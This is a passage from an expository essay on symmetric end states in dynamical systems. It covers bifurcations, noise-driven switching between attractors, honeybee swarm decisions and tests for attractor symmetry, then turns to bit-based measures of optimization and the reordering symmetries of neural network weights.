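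In practice, a long delay is very unlikely. For the square-root problem in continuous time, a start x is still undecided at time t, meaning within 1 of the center, if |x| is below about √2·e^(−8t). For a start picked at random between −1 and 1, the chance of this is about 1 in 2,100 at t = 1 and 1 in 6 million at t = 2. Lamport reports the same exponential decline for well-designed electronic circuits. In a note on *Buridan’s Principle*, he attributes the absence of dead asses to how unlikely one is to stand in exactly the wrong place.

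Computer engineers have to take this seriously because their machines make so many decisions. An arbiter is a circuit that decides, for example, whether a signal from a keyboard arrived before or after the current instruction began. If the signal arrives at just the wrong moment, the output can hover at 2.5 volts, between 0 volts ("no") and 5 volts ("yes"), and different parts of the computer may read it differently. According to Lamport's comments on an earlier paper, *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, many people found this hard to believe because the circuit has only discrete stable states. Mendler and Stroup cite theoretical and laboratory studies that confirmed the problem. The usual remedy is to wait a few more instructions before using the answer, which makes failure much rarer than other faults.

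Flint's code contains a small version of the trap. Its loop stops when the slope falls below a threshold, which happens near the top of the hump as well as near the roots. If someone overwrites the estimate with 10⁻⁹, the program stops at once and leaves 10⁻⁹ as its answer, although the objective there is almost 4. This stopping rule lets the program finish quickly, but it occasionally produces a wrong answer.

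### Two wells out of one

When the wells form gradually, a system normally starts at the very top of the hump. Replacing the 2 in the objective with an adjustable number a gives (x² − a)². When a is negative, the only minimum is at 0. As a rises past zero, the minimum at 0 turns into a hump, and two new minima appear at √a and −√a. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation, after the shape of the rest points plotted against a. A system that was resting at the symmetric point is now on top of the hump, and small disturbances determine which minimum it moves toward.

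*Universal features in the energetics of symmetry breaking* (Roldán, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that created such a split with a plastic bead one micrometer wide, suspended in water. The researchers switched a focused laser beam rapidly between two positions, so that it acted as two traps. When the trap centers were 910 nanometers apart, the bead moved in a single well. The researchers then moved one trap away until the distance was 1,110 nanometers, which produced two wells. At first the bead hopped between them, but by the end of the move it stayed in either the fixed trap or the moving one. After half a second, the researchers brought the traps back together. They repeated this cycle for at least 40 minutes at each setting, completing 480 cycles when the move took 2 seconds and 200 when it took 5.5 seconds. Because the bead carries electric charge, they could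 also apply a voltage that favored one trap, which is explicit symmetry breaking of adjustable strength.

In a strict sense, symmetry breaking requires an infinite system that can never cross from one state to the other. Roldán and colleagues extend the idea to finite systems that stay in one state for much longer than the process under study. Their main question was what happens to the bead's entropy, which measures the range of states open to it. Shrinking that range normally costs work, as when one compresses a gas. Here the range shrinks without extra work when the bead commits to a trap. If the bead chooses a trap with probability p, and the traps move slowly, the theory predicts an average entropy production of

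k ln p,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Entropy production means the change in the bead's own entropy plus the heat it gives to the water divided by the temperature. For an even choice, it is −0.69k. For an outcome with a probability of one in five, it is −1.61k, so the apparent loss is greater when the bead makes the less likely choice.

The measurements followed this formula except at the lowest probabilities, where there were few runs to average. The fast and slow moves gave almost the same results, which suggests that both were slow enough for the prediction to apply. The results do not conflict with the second law of thermodynamics. The apparent loss occurs only when one sorts the runs by outcome, and an equal amount of uncertainty about the outcome offsets it.

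Anyone who knows the label, which records the trap the bead settled in, can therefore use it to extract energy. The physicist Leo Szilard imagined an engine that lets a system settle into one of two states, detects which one, and then restores the symmetry in a way that depends on the result. In the ideal case, each cycle extracts an energy of kT ln 2 ≈ 0.69kT from the surrounding heat, where T is the temperature. Roldán and colleagues used a voltage at which the bead settled in the fixed trap with a probability of 0.35 and in the moving trap with a probability of 0.65. They then switched to a voltage favoring whichever trap held the bead before bringing the traps together. By their formula, these settings can yield at most about 0.62kT per cycle. They measured a smaller net gain. They didn't carry out the last step, slowly returning the voltage to its first value, which in principle can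 be done with almost no work.

The gain disappears without the label. Moving a bead from an unknown well into a chosen one takes at least kT ln 2 of work, a limit known as Landauer's principle. This minimum applies to physically erasing the difference between the two outcomes, not to forming a quotient on paper.

### Honeybees between equal nest sites

A honeybee swarm that has left its hive must agree on one new home. Several hundred scout bees inspect possible sites and advertise them on the surface of the swarm with waggle dances, which recruit other scouts. When two sites are equally good, the choice is symmetric between them, and the swarm must break that symmetry to avoid splitting up.

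In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley and co-workers (2011) set up two swarms, one at a time, on an island without natural nesting cavities. They offered each swarm two identical boxes and marked the scouts at one box with pink paint and those at the other with yellow. They recorded the stop signals, in which a bee butts her head against a dancer while giving a short buzz. Many such signals make a dancer more likely to stop. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other box and 24 from scouts of their own. Once a swarm had chosen, the signals came from both groups roughly in proportion to their numbers.

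Two further swarms had only one box to consider. Before the decision, 26 percent of the 38 dancers observed received stop signals, compared with 66 percent of 74 dancers when there were two boxes. This supports the view that the signals are part of a competition between scouts that favor different boxes. How the scouts tell the dancers apart is still unclear.

Seeley and co-workers used a mathematical model to study what the signals achieve. If scouts convert their rivals directly, or send stop signals to all dancers, the model swarm settles into a deadlock with equal numbers committed to each site. If scouts target their stop signals at dancers for the other site, and send them often enough, the deadlock becomes unstable and two attractors appear, one for each site. The swarm then settles into one of them at random. The experiment supports the idea that scouts target their signals, but the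 random outcome is a result of the model, since two swarms are far too few to show whether the outcomes split evenly.

Below the critical signal rate, equal support is itself an attractor, so the swarm returns to it after a push, and waiting longer doesn't break the deadlock. By Flint's perturbation test, the target would then be the undecided state. This differs from the case of Buridan's ass, which is at an unstable point where any offset grows.

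Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, show how such a deadlock could be useful. In their model, better sites need less stop signaling to break the tie. At a fixed signal rate, the swarm quickly picks one of two equally good sites at random but stays undecided between two equally poor ones, which leaves some scouts free to keep searching. In one simulation, the deadlock lasted until the scouts discovered a better third site, which the swarm chose. If nothing better turns up, a gradual increase in stop signaling would eventually force a choice between the poor sites. The researchers cite experiments in which swarms found a good site among four mediocre ones, which fits the model but doesn't test this mechanism directly.

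Real sites are rarely exactly equal in value. Gray, Franci and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent decision-making dynamics inspired by honeybees*, explain that a small difference deforms the pitchfork but leaves the behavior far from the critical point much the same. The swarm can also show hysteresis, meaning that its state depends on past as well as present conditions, so once it has chosen a site, a slight change in the relative values doesn't make it switch. The tilted square-root landscape also shows hysteresis. A state in the left well stays there until h exceeds 4.35 and, after crossing, returns only when h falls below −4.35.

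Gray and colleagues then built a similar model for a network of decision makers that each respond to their neighbors' opinions. When they pay little attention to one another, they all remain undecided. Above a critical level of attention, two opposite agreements become stable, and almost every starting state leads to one of them. A slight preference held by one member tilts the collective choice by an amount proportional to that member's centrality in the network.

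## Noise, waiting time and the merging of separate attractors

By Flint's perturbation test, the number of targets in the square-root problem depends on the size of the pushes. Random noise contains pushes of every size, but large ones are very rare, so the number of separate attractors in a noisy system depends on how long one watches it.

### Crossing the hump by chance

To add noise to the square-root problem in continuous time, let the state roll downhill while it also receives a steady stream of tiny, independent kicks:

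dx = −4x(x² − 2) dt + √(2D) dW.

Here dW stands for the kicks and D for their strength. Without a slope, the kicks would make the variance of x grow as 2Dt. For a particle in a liquid, D is proportional to the temperature.

Most kicks cancel each other, and the slope undoes most of what remains. To get from √2 to −√2, the state needs an unusually long run of kicks in one direction, enough to climb a hump of height 4. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) sketches why this takes so long by dividing time into equal stretches. In each stretch the state has a small chance p of getting over the hump, and if it fails, it falls back to the bottom and starts again. It therefore needs 1/p stretches on average. For weak noise, p shrinks roughly as e^(−4/D), so the wait grows roughly as e^(4/D). The most likely way up the hump is the downhill path in reverse.

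Chemists have long known this exponential as Arrhenius' law. Kramers' law, also called the Eyring–Kramers law, adds the factor in front:

mean wait ≈ 2π / √(V″(min)·|V″(top)|) · e^(barrier/D).

For (x² − 2)², the curvature is 16 at either root and −8 at the top of the hump, and the barrier height is 4. The mean wait before crossing is therefore about 0.555·e^(4/D), where 0.555 ≈ 2π/√128, and the crossing rate is about 1.80·e^(−4/D). The mean wait is about 30 time units at D = 1 and about 5 million at D = 0.25.

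The law is exact only in the limit of weak noise. In one dimension, an exact integral also gives the mean wait, which is about 35 for this objective at D = 1. At D = 0.25, the law and the integral agree to within a few percent. According to Berglund, mathematicians had no full proof of the law in several dimensions until 2004. *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) treats the harder case of particles with inertia.

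How long the state has been in a well has almost no bearing on how much longer it will stay. The chance that it has not crossed after s times the mean waiting time approaches e^(−s) as the noise weakens. At D = 0.25, someone who watches for 1,000 time units has only about one chance in 5,000 of seeing a crossing, and would reasonably report two attractors. At D = 1, the same observer would see a single run visit both roots, with about 30 crossings between them. In the long run, the density of the state at x is proportional to e^(−V(x)/D), which has equal peaks at √2 and −√2. This holds for any D above zero, so even with very weak noise, the state's position eventually gives no indication of which root it started near.

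Noise also merges end states that are not symmetric copies of each other. If we tilt the landscape with h = 0.1, the state still crosses in both directions, but at D = 0.25 it spends about three times as long on the positive side. A run that visits two end states therefore doesn't prove that they are equivalent. If they are related by symmetry, the state also spends equal time in each.

Families of copies can merge in stages. The objective

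(x² − 2)² + 4(y² − 2)²

has the same four minima as the earlier example with two coordinates, and sign changes still map them onto each other, but the barrier is 4 in the x direction and 16 in the y direction. At D = 1, the sign of x changes about every 30 time units and the sign of y about every 1.2 million. Over a single time unit, the state usually stays at one of four minima. Over 10,000 units it behaves as if there were two attractors, one for each sign of y, and over 100 million units as if there were one. Symmetry alone could not determine whether to count four, two or one, but here the length of the observation does. For systems with more than two stable states, the theory that Berglund reviews arranges them in a hierarchy of this kind.

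### Drift around the circle

The minima of (x² + y² − 2)² form a circle, and the kicks move the state freely along it because the potential there is flat. The circle has radius √2, so the variance of the angle grows approximately as D·t. At D = 0.25, the state drifts by about a radian in 4 time units, whereas crossing between two separate wells would take millions of time units.

| Noise strength D | Mean wait between √2 and −√2 | Time to drift about a radian on the circle |
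|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 million | 4 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 |

Reducing the noise from 1 to 0.1 makes the drift only ten times slower, so a single point on the circle is a poor candidate for a goal in almost any noisy setting. A single root can remain a good candidate for a very long time.

With noise, the state on the circle eventually spends equal time near every point, while a randomly kicked ball on the endless table wanders further and further and never settles into a long-run distribution of positions. This gives only limited support to Flint's view that a billiard table has no target, because a real table has edges, and a randomly kicked ball would in time cover it as evenly as the state covers the circle.

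### Why a large magnet keeps its direction

A magnet pointing up has the same energy as one pointing down, and heat kicks its atoms constantly, yet a refrigerator magnet doesn't reverse. To see the effect of size, tie N copies of the square-root system together so tightly that they all share one value of x. Each copy receives its own kicks, and these partly cancel, so the shared value behaves like a single system with noise D/N. The mean wait becomes

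0.555·e^(4N/D).

At D = 1 it is 30 time units for a single copy, 4.9 million for four, and about 10¹⁷ for ten.

Very small magnetic grains behave much like this, because their atoms turn together and the barrier is proportional to the volume. A common estimate of the time between reversals is about a nanosecond multiplied by e^(B/kT), where B is the barrier and kT the thermal energy. A grain with B/kT = 25 reverses about once a minute, while one of the same material with twice the volume reverses about once in 160,000 years.

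In larger magnets, a small region usually flips first, and its boundary then spreads through the rest. The boundary adds energy because the atoms on either side of it point in opposite directions, so the energy barrier to reversal grows with the boundary's area. For a cube of side L, the barrier grows as L², and the waiting time still grows exponentially, but with L² rather than the volume L³. In a chain of atoms that interact only with their neighbors, the boundary is a single link however long the chain is, so the barrier does not grow with length. A long chain therefore keeps no common direction at any temperature above absolute zero.

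For any finite N, the wait for a switch between the attractors is finite, so the average of x approaches zero as the time goes to infinity. The system then has one symmetric long-run state. If N goes to infinity while the time stays fixed, the average remains near √2 or −√2. Strict symmetry breaking therefore requires an infinite system, with N taken to infinity before the time.

Physicists often make the same point by adding a small tilt, here an extra energy term −hx for each of the N copies, with h = 10⁻⁶. At D = 1, a single copy spends almost equal time on the two sides. But the energy difference grows with N, and ten million tied copies favor the positive side by a factor of more than a trillion. The average ends at √2 if N grows without limit before h is reduced to zero, and at zero if the order is reversed. Taking the limit of large N first fits everyday magnets better, since no experiment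 lasts long enough for the other order to apply. On the circle, the time for N tied copies to drift by a radian grows only in proportion to N, but it also becomes infinite as N grows without limit.

In "More Is Different" (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson compared molecules of different sizes. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen atom can pass through the triangle by quantum tunneling, which requires no heat, inverting the molecule about 30 billion times a second. A pyramid with the nitrogen on one side would have a positive and a negative end, but in ammonia's stationary states both orientations contribute equally, so the charges balance. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape but much heavier atoms. Anderson noted that nobody had observed it inverting at a measurable rate, although theory implied that it eventually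 would.

His next example is sugar, whose molecules have about 40 atoms. Living things make only one of its two mirror-image forms, while a chemical reaction near equilibrium produces both in equal amounts. At normal temperatures, neither tunneling nor heat turns one form into the other. The laws are equally symmetric for ammonia and sugar. But a chemist has good reason to treat the two orientations of ammonia as one substance and the two forms of sugar as different ones, because ammonia switches in far less time than an ordinary observation takes, while sugar would take far longer.

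### Merging without noise

Chaotic attractors can merge even without random kicks. Grebogi, Ott and Yorke (1983) showed that an attractor can change suddenly when it collides with an unstable periodic orbit, a repeating motion that the system leaves after the slightest disturbance. They called such collisions crises. In an attractor-merging crisis, two or more attractors join, and a single run then switches between them at irregular intervals. When the attractors are copies of each other, the new attractor has symmetries that the old ones lacked. *A Note on Symmetries of Invariant Sets with Compact Group Actions* credits Pascal Chossat and Martin Golubitsky (1988) with showing in numerical experiments that the symmetry of attractors can change as a parameter varies. A change that adds symmetry is called a symmetry-increasing bifurcation.

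The merger of the square-root program's two chaotic ranges, at a step size just under 0.2, is such a bifurcation. The update can be written as x → (1 + 8η)x − 4ηx³. For positive x, the result is largest when x = √((1 + 8η)/(12η)), and it is exactly zero when x = √((1 + 8η)/(4η)). As η increases, the largest result rises until it coincides with the point that leads to zero. A little algebra shows that this happens when

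1 + 8η = 3√3/2, or η ≈ 0.1998.

At that step size, the chaotic ranges of positive and negative estimates both touch 0, an unstable fixed point and therefore the simplest kind of unstable periodic orbit. Since symmetric copies of an attractor cannot partly overlap, the two ranges become a single symmetric attractor.

Just after the merger, the estimate crosses zero only occasionally. To cross from the positive side at η = 0.2, it must land within about 0.023 of 1.041. The next step then takes it slightly past 1.803, and the step after that takes it below zero. The estimate therefore stays on one side for dozens of steps at a time, and a short printout would look as if there were still two attractors.

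Dellnitz, Golubitsky and Melbourne (1992), in *Mechanisms of Symmetry Creation*, use updates with the same sign symmetry to show that attractors can also gain symmetry without copies colliding. Schenker and Swift (1997), in *Observing the Symmetry of Attractors*, found a related case in a simulated ring of six electrical oscillators. Combining rotations and reflections of the ring with reversal of all the signs gives 24 symmetries. Between couplings of −4.2765 and −4.2766, the chaotic attractor's stabilizer grew from three members to twelve, so the number of copies fell from eight to two.

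Four copies of the attractor merged at once, although Schenker and Swift had expected the symmetry to increase in two steps. The motion then stayed for several thousand iterations near one of the four former attractors, which they call ghosts, and wandered elsewhere for a few hundred iterations before returning to any of the four. The new attractor was more than four times as large as an old one because it also included the region between them. When they changed the coupling back, the system settled at random on one of the four original attractors.

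There are eight end states just before this change and two just after it, but the equations have 24 symmetries in both cases. If goals correspond to attractors, the number of goals can therefore change while the symmetry of the laws stays the same. A single attractor may also combine only some of the copies.

Noise can cause similar hopping before the attractors merge. *Multistability, noise and attractor-hopping* studies systems with many coexisting end states and traces one such effect to a bifurcation involving two chaotic saddles. These are chaotic sets that hold the motion only temporarily, and how long it stays there follows a scaling law like that of a crisis.

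### Detecting the symmetry of an attractor

In a system with many coordinates, it can be hard to tell from a simulation whether two copies have already merged. The simplest test is to plot the run, apply a symmetry and see whether the picture changes. Schenker and Swift worked out which plots are suitable. For the ring of oscillators, one of their plots adds the six positions as arrows pointing to the corners of a hexagon, so moving every oscillator one place along the ring rotates the plot by 60 degrees.

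A plot can hide a difference between copies but cannot create one. For example, if the only symmetry is changing the sign of x, the set of points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) isn't symmetric, but its projection onto the x-axis, −1 and 1, is. Schenker and Swift prove that such accidents are exceptional if the plot preserves enough of the system's symmetries. Their hexagonal plot did not preserve all of them. Moving the oscillators three places and reversing all the signs leaves the plot unchanged, so they needed a second view to check whether the attractor had that symmetry.

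Another approach uses an average instead of a plot, as in the Lorenz system, where a long-run average of zero accompanied a symmetric attractor. In *Detecting the Symmetry of Attractors*, Barany, Dellnitz and Golubitsky (1993) convert the states into points in an auxiliary space and average these points over a slightly thickened version of the attractor. They prove that the average point normally has the same symmetry as the attractor. A computer can apply such a test automatically across many parameter values. But Schenker and Swift point out that a computed average is never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on the dynamics.

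Near a merger, the average converges very slowly. If a state hops at random between two sides with a mean wait τ, the average of its sign over a long time T typically differs from zero by about √(τ/T). Getting this down to 0.01 takes a run of about 10,000 mean waits. A person can instead see the jump between sides on a plot, which is why Schenker and Swift prefer plots near such bifurcations. One jump isn't conclusive, though, because the system may have left a temporary state that it will never return to.

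Schneider and Grassberger (1997), in *Studying Attractor Symmetries by Means of Cross Correlation Sums*, count close pairs of points instead. They apply a symmetry to a set of states from a run, then count the pairs of one original and one transformed state that lie within a distance ε of each other. They divide this count by the number of equally close pairs within the original set. The ratio is near 1 if the attractor has the symmetry, and falls to zero as ε shrinks if the original and transformed attractors are separate. It also indicates how badly an attractor violates a symmetry.

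Schneider and Grassberger applied the method to a model of how a six-legged animal walks, again with six oscillators in a ring, and compared their results with an earlier study by Kroon and Stewart that had used averages. At one setting, they followed a run for 500,000 time units and cut it into 100 pieces. For one reflection, the ratio switched between 0 and 1 across the pieces, typically after about 10,000 time units. A short record from such a run can make a symmetric attractor look asymmetric. At neighboring settings, Kroon and Stewart had reported only the ring's six rotations as symmetries, but Schneider and Grassberger conclude that the attractor there probably has all twelve rotations and reflections.

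Long transients cause other errors. At another setting, the pattern that Kroon and Stewart described turned out to be temporary, and the final attractor had a different symmetry. Schneider and Grassberger therefore discarded at least the first 10,000 time units of each run and spread 5,000 sample points over a long period. A ratio that hardly changes with ε suggests that the record mixes two kinds of motion, but it doesn't show whether the system will keep switching between them or has left one for good.

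Laboratory averages have the same limitation. *A Note on Symmetries of Invariant Sets with Compact Group Actions* describes an experiment on convection in a rotating circular container. The time-averaged flow was circularly symmetric near the wall but remained disordered near the center. The experiment could average only over a finite period, so this disorder doesn't show whether the attractor itself lacks the symmetry.

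## Counting optimization when several end states are equally good

Flint's definition requires a target configuration set that is small compared with the basin of attraction, but it doesn't include a measure of smallness. Other writers have proposed measures in bits, where each additional bit halves the share of possibilities that the target takes up. When several end states are equally good, the number of bits depends on whether the target contains one of them or all of them.

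### Two ways to count

The measure in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a preference ordering, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best. One counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached and compares them with the total:

optimization power = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes counts as log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization. If there are infinitely many outcomes, the calculation also requires a measure, which assigns a size to each set of outcomes.

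Outcomes that tie with the one reached count as at least as good, so they enlarge the target. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) illustrates this with three coin flips ranked by the number of heads. Three heads are worth 3 bits because only one of the eight sequences does that well. Two heads, in any order, are worth 1 bit because four sequences contain at least two. In this example, sequences tie exactly when reordering the coins turns one into the other. If someone instead ranked three heads and three tails equally, the formula would treat that tie the same way, even though no reordering connects them.

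The alternative is to measure how much less uncertain the end state is than the starting state, without using ranks. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and for N equally likely states it is log₂ N bits. In a post on optimization and reversible physics, Daniel C describes optimization as a fall in entropy. Daniel C's example is building materials, which could start out scattered in many ways but end up as the house in the architect's plans.

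The fall in entropy depends only on the dynamics and the distribution of starting states. It is therefore closer to Flint's definition, which also depends on where a system goes, regardless of whether anyone wants it to go there. A machine that reliably produced the worst possible outcome would score well. A measure based on ranking states can even give the opposite result to one based on falling entropy. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) considers two gases that start in separate halves of a container and then mix. If we rank states by how well mixed they are, the gas moves up the ranking as its entropy rises, although no part of the container does any optimizing.

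### Seven bits, ten bits and the label

Suppose we run three square-root problems at once, with the objective

(x² − 2)² + (y² − 2)² + (z² − 2)²

and each coordinate starting between −2 and 2. We divide the range of x into 16 equal intervals and the ranges of y and z into 8 each, which gives 1,024 cells, and treat all of them as equally likely starts. In continuous time no coordinate changes sign, so 128 starting cells lead to each of the eight minima (±√2, ±√2, ±√2). Each minimum lies in a cell of its own.

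If the target is the whole family, which occupies 8 of the 1,024 cells, reaching it counts as 7 bits of optimization. If the target is only the cell the system reached, the count is 10 bits. The extra 3 bits are the label, which here is the three signs that identify which of the 8 cells the system reached.

Entropy falls from 10 bits at the start to 3 at the end, which is also a difference of 7 bits. Looking at where the system ended up would remove the remaining 3 bits of uncertainty, but we shouldn't count them as optimization by the system, because our observation removed them.

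Here the starting state determines the label, but noise can also determine it. If strong kicks early in the run randomize all three signs, the end state carries no information about the starting state, but the counts are still 7 and 10.

The two measures agree on 7 bits for the family only because the system reaches the eight cells equally often. If half of all runs ended in one cell and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven, the end state would have an entropy of 2.4 bits, so entropy would fall by 7.6 bits. Yudkowsky's measure would still give 7 bits if the eight cells tied for first place.

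### A system that reaches one named cell

A different system could end every run in the all-positive cell, for example by removing any minus signs in a last step. Its entropy would fall from 10 bits to zero, which counts as 10 bits of optimization without anyone having to look up the result. If its dynamics had the sign symmetries, mirrored starts would lead to mirrored ends, so something in the program must break those symmetries by singling out one cell.

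Suppose three switches set the signs of the one-cell system's final cell. If we flip one, all later runs end in the same new cell. The symmetric system has no such switches, so we can only redirect it by changing its start or pushing it during the run. If we set the switches at random before each run, we can learn 3 bits about them from the one-cell system's end state, but nothing about the start.

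| Bits | Eight cells, label from start | Eight cells, label from noise | One named cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy, switches known | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Optimization power, eight cells tied for first | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average optimization power, only the named cell preferred | 1.25 | 1.25 | 10 |
| What the end reveals about the start | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| What the end reveals about random switches | 0 | 0 | 3 |

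The average is 1.25 bits because the symmetric system reaches the named cell in one run out of eight, scoring 10 bits, and scores zero in the others. If all eight cells are equally good, Yudkowsky's measure gives both systems the same score. This is reasonable, since someone indifferent between the cells gains nothing from the extra precision.

We have to fix the preference ranking before the run, though. Altair acknowledges in a comment on the draft that a ranking chosen afterward can make any system look like a strong optimizer. Even a system that stopped in a random cell would score 10 bits.

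Yudkowsky raises the same worry about a random-looking string of 30 coin flips, which some mind might have wanted. He answers that positing a goal should shorten the total message needed to describe what happens, including the part that states the goal. He doesn't apply this test to equivalent end states, but it can be applied to the grid. Without positing a goal, reporting the end cells of n runs takes 10n bits. The grid contains 128 families of eight copies, so naming the target family takes 7 bits, and each run then needs 3 more to identify which copy it reached. For one run, the message is 10 bits long either way. For two runs, it shrinks from 20 bits to 13. If every run ends in the same cell, naming that cell takes 10 bits in total, regardless of the number of runs.

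By this test, one run cannot show whether the goal is a cell or a family, but several runs usually can. The test also favors grouping copies over grouping unrelated end states. Naming an arbitrary set of eight cells takes about 65 bits, so it shortens the message only from the tenth run onwards. (These figures leave out the cost of describing the grid and its symmetries.)

### Where the lost information goes

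As Daniel C explains, the known laws of physics are reversible at the finest level, so two different complete states of the world never develop into the same one. If 128 starting cells all lead to one final cell, something else must preserve the difference between them. He lists three ways this can happen. The process can release the missing information as waste heat. An agent can measure the system and keep the information in its memory. Or the agent may already have a record of the starting state and can use it to clear the system's copy without increasing entropy anywhere.

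If the information leaves as heat, the symmetric system has to get rid of 7 bits and the one-cell system 10. By Landauer's principle, they release at least 4.9kT and 6.9kT of heat, respectively. When noise sets the label, the symmetric system can pass on all 10 bits about its starting state, but it takes in 3 new bits from the surroundings, so it still gets rid of a net 7 bits. Fixing the label therefore requires getting rid of 3 more bits, a physical difference between the systems that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

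Reversibility also means that the total entropy of everything cannot fall. We get a positive count only when we measure just the part that interests us. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position requires moving one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps into a photon that flies off into space. The operation counts as optimization because people care about the switch and not about the photon.

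### Changing the description

One reader of Flint's essay objected that such counts depend on how one describes the space of states. Suppose the program also has a memory register with 1,024 possible values and sets it to zero at every step. There are now about a million cells but still eight final ones, so the score rises from 7 to 17 bits, although the program is no better at finding square roots. The score for a single final cell rises from 10 to 20 bits, so the difference between the two scores is still 3 bits.

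Other additions do change it, such as a coin that lies beside the computer and that nothing ever touches. With the coin included, there are 2,048 cells and 16 end states. The family is still worth 7 bits, but a single end state is now worth 11. Turning the coin over is a symmetry of the dynamics, so the label grows to 4 bits even though the coin has nothing to do with the program.

Reversible physics partly answers the objection about the register. A real register cannot lose its old value without some other physical change, so clearing it is a physical effect, and a purely imaginary register does not belong in a description of physical configurations. But a larger real register would still raise the score without making the original problem harder.

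The result also depends on what one expects to happen without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott, 2023) replaces the plain count of outcomes with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the agent did nothing. Two bits of optimization power then mean that the default chance of doing at least as well was one in four. If the state would roll downhill anyway, its default probability of reaching some member of the family is 1, so reaching the family counts as 0 bits. Its default probability of reaching one specified cell is 1/8, so steering it there counts as 3 bits, all of which come from selecting which member it reaches.

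Altair gives a related example of space probes that land on a foggy planet and roll into craters. We would be surprised to find them gathered at the bottom if we didn't know the terrain, but not once we know the craters are there.

A measure of optimization based on utilities instead of ranks would account for how much better one outcome is than another. Adding a constant to all utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, should not change the measure, because it does not change an agent's choices. MacDermott considers a version that meets this requirement by comparing every utility with that of the worst outcome. However, its result depends on which outcomes are listed, so adding an extremely bad outcome changes the score even if that outcome has no chance of occurring.

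He also examines the proposal in John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), which treats optimizing a system as making its state shorter to describe in a particular code. The code gives shorter descriptions to states with higher utility and equally long ones to tied states. The number of bits saved depends on the scale chosen for utility, not on the number of targets. If each of our eight target cells has utility 7 and every other cell has utility 0, moving from an ordinary cell to a target saves 7 bits, as it would if there were only one target. Doubling all the utilities doubles the saving to 14 bits, although the agent would make the same choices.

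Daniel C looks for a measure that doesn't depend on an observer's beliefs, and considers algorithmic entropy, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that exactly describes a state. This length depends on the programming language, but he cites an argument that the effect is small for realistic computers. It could still outweigh a 3-bit label, though it would matter much less for reordered copies of a neural network, where the label can run to thousands of bits. The program has to reproduce the exact state, including its label, so using algorithmic entropy already means treating copies as different.

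### Counting in the quotient

Taking the quotient by the sign changes reduces the 1,024 cells to 128 points, one for each family. The system ends at a single point, which counts as log₂ 128 = 7 bits of optimization. Entropy also falls by 7 bits, from 7 to 0, so the two measures agree and no label remains. If we also treat turning the coin over as a symmetry, the count excludes the coin too.

The register is harder to remove. The quotient by the sign changes leaves the score at 17 bits. Shuffling the register's 1,023 nonzero values is also a symmetry, because each of them turns into zero at the next step, so we could merge them too. That would leave two values, zero and nonzero, and a score of 8 bits if we count every point in the quotient equally.

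But the same procedure can also remove the optimization we wanted to measure. Suppose a system jumps to one particular cell in a single step from any start. Any shuffle of the other 1,023 cells is a symmetry of its dynamics, so the full quotient has only two points, the target and everything else. Counting them equally gives 1 bit instead of 10. Weighting each point by the number of cells it contains restores the 10 bits, but it also restores the 17 bits for the register.

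The choice of weights also matters in the original square-root problem. Let x be equally likely to lie anywhere between −2 and 2, and let the target be all values within 0.01 of either root. The target takes up one hundredth of the range, which gives 6.64 bits. In the quotient, where u = x², the target is the interval from about 1.972 to 2.028. If all values of u between 0 and 4 are equally likely, the target takes up 1.41 percent of the range, which gives 6.14 bits. The result is half a bit lower because equal steps in u are not equal steps in x. Carrying the original probabilities over to u restores the 6.64 bits, but the quotient alone doesn't determine which distribution to use.

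## Neural networks with reordered neurons

The label took three bits for the grid of 1,024 cells. It can take thousands of bits for a neural network, because there are many ways to reorder the neurons without changing what the network computes.

A small network has inputs, an output and a layer of hidden neurons between them. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed curve, the activation function, to the sum. The output is the sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight. A loss measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Training usually starts from random weights and lowers the loss by gradient descent, as in Flint's program but with all the weights changing at once.

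With a single input and the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, a network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ tanh(w₁x) + a₂ tanh(w₂x) + … + aₘ tanh(wₘx).

Because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights changes the list of weights but not the function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), changing the signs of both wᵢ and aᵢ also leaves the function unchanged. A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a parameter symmetry. There are m! ways to order the neurons and 2ᵐ ways to choose the signs. If every neuron has at least one nonzero weight and no two neurons have the same weights up to sign, the stabilizer contains only the identity, and the solution has m!·2ᵐ copies.

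For 512 neurons, reordering alone gives about 10¹¹⁶⁶ copies, so it takes 3,875 bits to specify one of them. The sign flips add another 512 bits. If every order is equally likely, a target that includes only one order scores 3,875 bits more than a target that includes them all. That difference is small compared with the size of the weights themselves. With 784 inputs and 10 outputs, the network has about 400,000 weights, which take up 13 million bits at 32 bits each.

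### Eight copies of two neurons

The network f(x) = tanh(2x) + 3·tanh(4x) has weights (w₁, a₁; w₂, a₂) = (2, 1; 4, 3). Flipping the signs of both weights in one or both neurons gives (−2, −1; 4, 3), (2, 1; −4, −3) and (−2, −1; −4, −3). Swapping the neurons in the original and in each of these three gives four more, so 2!·2² = 8 weight settings compute the same function.

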